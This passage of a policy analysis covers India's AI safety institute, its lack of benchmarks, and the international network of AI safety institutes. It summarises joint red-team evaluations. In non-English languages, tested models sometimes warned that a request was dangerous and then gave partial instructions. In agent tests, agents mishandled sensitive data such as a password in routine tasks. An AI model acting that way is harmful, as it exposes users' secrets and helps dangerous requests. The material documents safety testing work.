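Vatsa's complaint that India has no AI safety benchmark of its own can be partly checked against the 13 projects. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, so that different people can compare models on the same terms. Most of the 13 projects were never going to produce one, since a deepfake detector or an unlearning method is not itself a benchmark, though it may need one to prove that it works.

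The clearest exception is the work by Digital Futures Lab and Karya, whose title mentions "digital public goods" for benchmarking gender bias in agricultural language models. Such a benchmark could show, for example, whether a farming chatbot gives women worse advice about credit or land. The fairness tests at IIIT Delhi, Track-LLM and Anvil might also lead to benchmarks if their developers publish the test cases and scoring rules. The Mission has tried to fund this kind of work, but only a published test set would be evidence against Vatsa's claim. The agricultural project was selected only a year before he spoke, so it may not have been finished.

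His claim also covers the whole country, so the 13 projects are not enough to prove it. A safety benchmark from any Indian laboratory would refute it, but whether a test qualifies depends largely on what counts as safety. A test for gender bias qualifies under the Mission's broad use of the word, though someone worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons might still say that India has no safety benchmark.

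Vatsa's other complaint, that scientific models do not use benchmarks developed independently in India, would be harder to address. IndiaAI can pay a university to write a test, and its stress-testing call sensibly excludes "one-off benchmarks lacking reusability". But the institute has not yet had a chance to earn the reputation it would need to persuade developers in California or Beijing to run that test before they release a model.

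## India's place among national AI safety institutes

Testing bodies elsewhere have built this kind of reputation partly by working together. Ten of them belong to an international network that runs joint tests and publishes guidance on evaluating AI, but India is not a member.

### The network and its members

*The AI Safety Institute International Network*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched it. Its ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the network's founding document, the Seoul Statement of Intent, but did not become initial members. The members' experts first met in San Francisco on 20 and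 21 November 2024. In the network's mission statement, the members committed to aligning their research, testing and guidance.

In December 2025 the group dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The focus on measurement makes entry harder for a country like India, because the group now has little use for a member that brings only policy positions.

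*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, the network's July 2026 statement from the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the same ten members and mentions no observers. India was therefore outside the network at that point.

India did not become a member of the network by hosting the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, though the network's plans for the event could give that impression. UK AISI, the network's coordinator, announced in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that members would meet at the summit. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, also expected discussions to continue there.

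Outsiders can still use what the network publishes. Its first best-practice guide, completed in July 2026, is meant for third-party evaluators, and an Indian university could follow it now. It covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep proper logs. But India has no vote on the next guidance, which will emphasize AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks).

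### Testing Hindi and Telugu without India

The network has published three joint testing exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, used the reports to establish what each member did. In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models, which performed much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

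The second exercise, led by Singapore in February 2025, covered ten languages, including Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as crime and privacy, and Singapore used them to test two openly downloadable models. A third model rated whether each answer was acceptable, and human reviewers checked its ratings.

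Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. In Telugu and several other languages, the models sometimes warned that a request was dangerous but then gave partial instructions.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents and added Hindi. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave each agent a task and a set of simulated tools. One task might be to post some tweets from a file in which one tweet contained a password. A safe agent would leave the password out or ask the user what to do. Two other models then judged the agent's behaviour, and the team measured how often they were wrong:

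discrepancy rate = tasks where judge and human disagree ÷ tasks the human could assess

Adan and colleagues report that the discrepancy rate ranged from 15 to 41 per cent depending on the judge, and that in most risk categories it was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Tossing a coin on a pass-or-fail question would produce a rate of about 50 per cent, so the worst of these results are not much use. One judge was a small model whose developer claims support only for English, which probably explains part of the problem.

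These results are a good argument for including India in the network. It tested two major Indian languages without an Indian member, but Vij and colleagues acknowledge that most languages had few reviewers and that literal translations are not enough. India could supply more reviewers, as well as prompts written the way people in Hyderabad or Lucknow type.

### Summits, pledges and agreements

India has been much more active in AI diplomacy than in joint testing. It signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's 2023 summit and joined the ministerial statement at Seoul, both of which endorse the idea of safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Twenty-seven countries and the EU backed the ministerial statement. India did not sign the separate Seoul Statement of Intent, which founded the network of safety institutes.

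India then co-chaired the Paris summit of February 2025 with France, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *India-France AI Policy Roundtable*. It also belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum tied to the OECD's AI principles. MeitY hosted the partnership's council in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, and ministers from Singapore and South Korea chaired it (GPAI, 2026). India's roles in the summit and the partnership did not require it to test a model.

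The council met alongside the AI Impact Summit, which drew hundreds of thousands of people over six days. Perrigo (2026), in TIME, called it the largest AI summit ever held and the fourth in a series that began as a forum for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI.

At the summit, Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by Indian and foreign AI companies. The companies agreed to share anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also agreed to strengthen evaluations across languages and cultures. Neither promise requires companies to submit models for testing before release or gives the institute a task. The promise on languages is close to the institute's mandate, however. Without an outside body to check the companies' evaluations, the public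 has to rely on the results the companies report.

India's international agreements on AI have mostly involved other parts of the government:

- In February 2025, India and the EU promised closer cooperation between the European AI Office, which is a network member, and the IndiaAI Mission.
- In September 2025, IndiaAI and a government medical research institute joined a network of health regulators, as HealthAI (2025) announced.
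- On 15 November 2026, India and nine other countries signed a US-led declaration on AI supply chains. One of its five proposed areas of work is AI security and resilience, according to IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026).

The institute may have unpublicised agreements of its own, but until it has separate legal standing, IndiaAI would presumably have to sign on its behalf.

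During the network's third exercise, testers noticed that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes followed up with a joint study of 12 routine office tasks, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). Each institute built its own scenarios and scoring criteria, and they compared results. India could propose a similar study to either institute without joining the network.

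### Britain, Singapore and India compared

| | United Kingdom | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Government department | Nanyang Technological University | IndiaAI Mission |
| Mandate | Serious risks from advanced AI, mainly to security | Testing, safer model design, content assurance | Tools and benchmarks, governance frameworks, training, preparedness |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | About 12 authors on each 2025 joint test | No published figure |
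| Unreleased models | Access by voluntary agreement | No known arrangement | No known arrangement |
| Published tests | More than 30 models covered by December 2025 | Led or co-led all three joint exercises | None known |

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its mandate. The institute now concentrates on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. India's portfolio, by contrast, emphasizes bias and deepfakes. Both choices are reasonable, but a country that wants to be consulted about the most advanced models needs some expertise in the security risks that Britain prioritizes.

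It also needs access to those models, which would depend on developers' cooperation, as British access does. Anthropic, for example, let the British institute test Claude Opus 4 before its release in May 2025. A company can share an unreleased model fairly safely with a single government team that has its own security rules. It would be much more reluctant to send one to a dozen Indian universities and companies, some of which might be competitors. The hub-and-spoke design is therefore a handicap for this kind of testing, unless the hub does the work itself.

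Singapore is the more realistic model for India. Its institute is based at a university, relies on academic researchers and has become influential without a leading AI developer in the country. In the second exercise, it ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its open-source testing platform. It also led the analysis, wrote the reviewers' guide and built the scoring tool, while most other members translated prompts and reviewed answers.

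That exercise was in effect a hub-and-spoke arrangement, and it worked because the hub could run the models and set the scoring rules. India has planned the spokes in some detail but has not yet shown that it has a hub that can do both.

### Speaking for developing countries

Many of the institute's supporters hope it will represent countries that have little say over AI. A Tech Policy Press article argued in December 2024 that India could run the first safety institute in the "Global South" (roughly, developing countries) and act as a bridge between rich and poor countries. Kenya's place in the network weakens the claim to be first. The broader argument is still plausible, because India has a huge population of AI users, dozens of languages and long experience of providing digital services to poor people. The Hindustan Times opinion piece warned that if India waits, others will define AI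 safety for the developing world and India will "inherit their answers".

India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, made a similar claim at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026. He argued that developing countries could not participate meaningfully in AI governance until they closed their capacity gaps, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).

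Shrivastava, the Mission's chief operating officer, was more specific at the India Mobile Congress on 7 October. According to Business Standard, he said the United States and China should not make AI rules alone, and that India, as "one of the leaders of Global South", should be part of the consultation along with other countries. China's president, Xi Jinping, had visited Washington in late September, and he and President Trump had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits.

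He has a fair point about rules, because if the United States and China agreed on how developers must test or restrict advanced models, the agreement would affect Indians too. His case is weaker for the incident channel, which is mainly a way for two rivals to avoid misunderstandings and might work less well with more participants.

A country can lead in the science of AI testing by running good evaluations of other people's models, as Singapore has done. Arun (2025), in *Time to Launch Strategic AI Limitation Talks?*, took the common view that influence depends on technical output, and argued that India would need cutting-edge models of its own to have a serious voice. This is probably true of talks between the United States and China, two countries that matter to each other because their companies build the most powerful systems, but it is too demanding a standard for testing.

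Kenya's experience suggests that membership alone would not be enough. Kenyan researchers wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, which brought local risks into the test. But Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any models. Singapore ran the tasks, using its own scoring rules. Canada, a rich country, has no record of running models either, so lack of money doesn't fully explain the pattern, and both countries may have preferred this division of work. Still, a member that cannot run its own tests depends on others to decide which of its concerns to examine. India is better placed than Kenya to run its own tests because the Mission already has a large supply of subsidised chips.

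India would also need other developing countries to accept it as their representative. According to The Week's opinion piece *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), India stayed out of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative based in Shanghai with 29 participating countries, though many members of the BRICS group of emerging economies joined. The piece suggests security concerns and India's geopolitical alignments as possible reasons for its absence. Signing the American supply-chain declaration four months later may make India look less neutral to other developing countries.

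Non-governmental groups have already started more practical cooperation. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data listed the launch of a Global South Network on AI Safety and Evaluation among the New Delhi summit's events. Its organisers included Digital Futures Lab, the Indian group building the gender-bias benchmark for agriculture under a Mission grant. The institute could host such a network permanently and give it computing time, which would probably strengthen India's claim to leadership more than another summit declaration.
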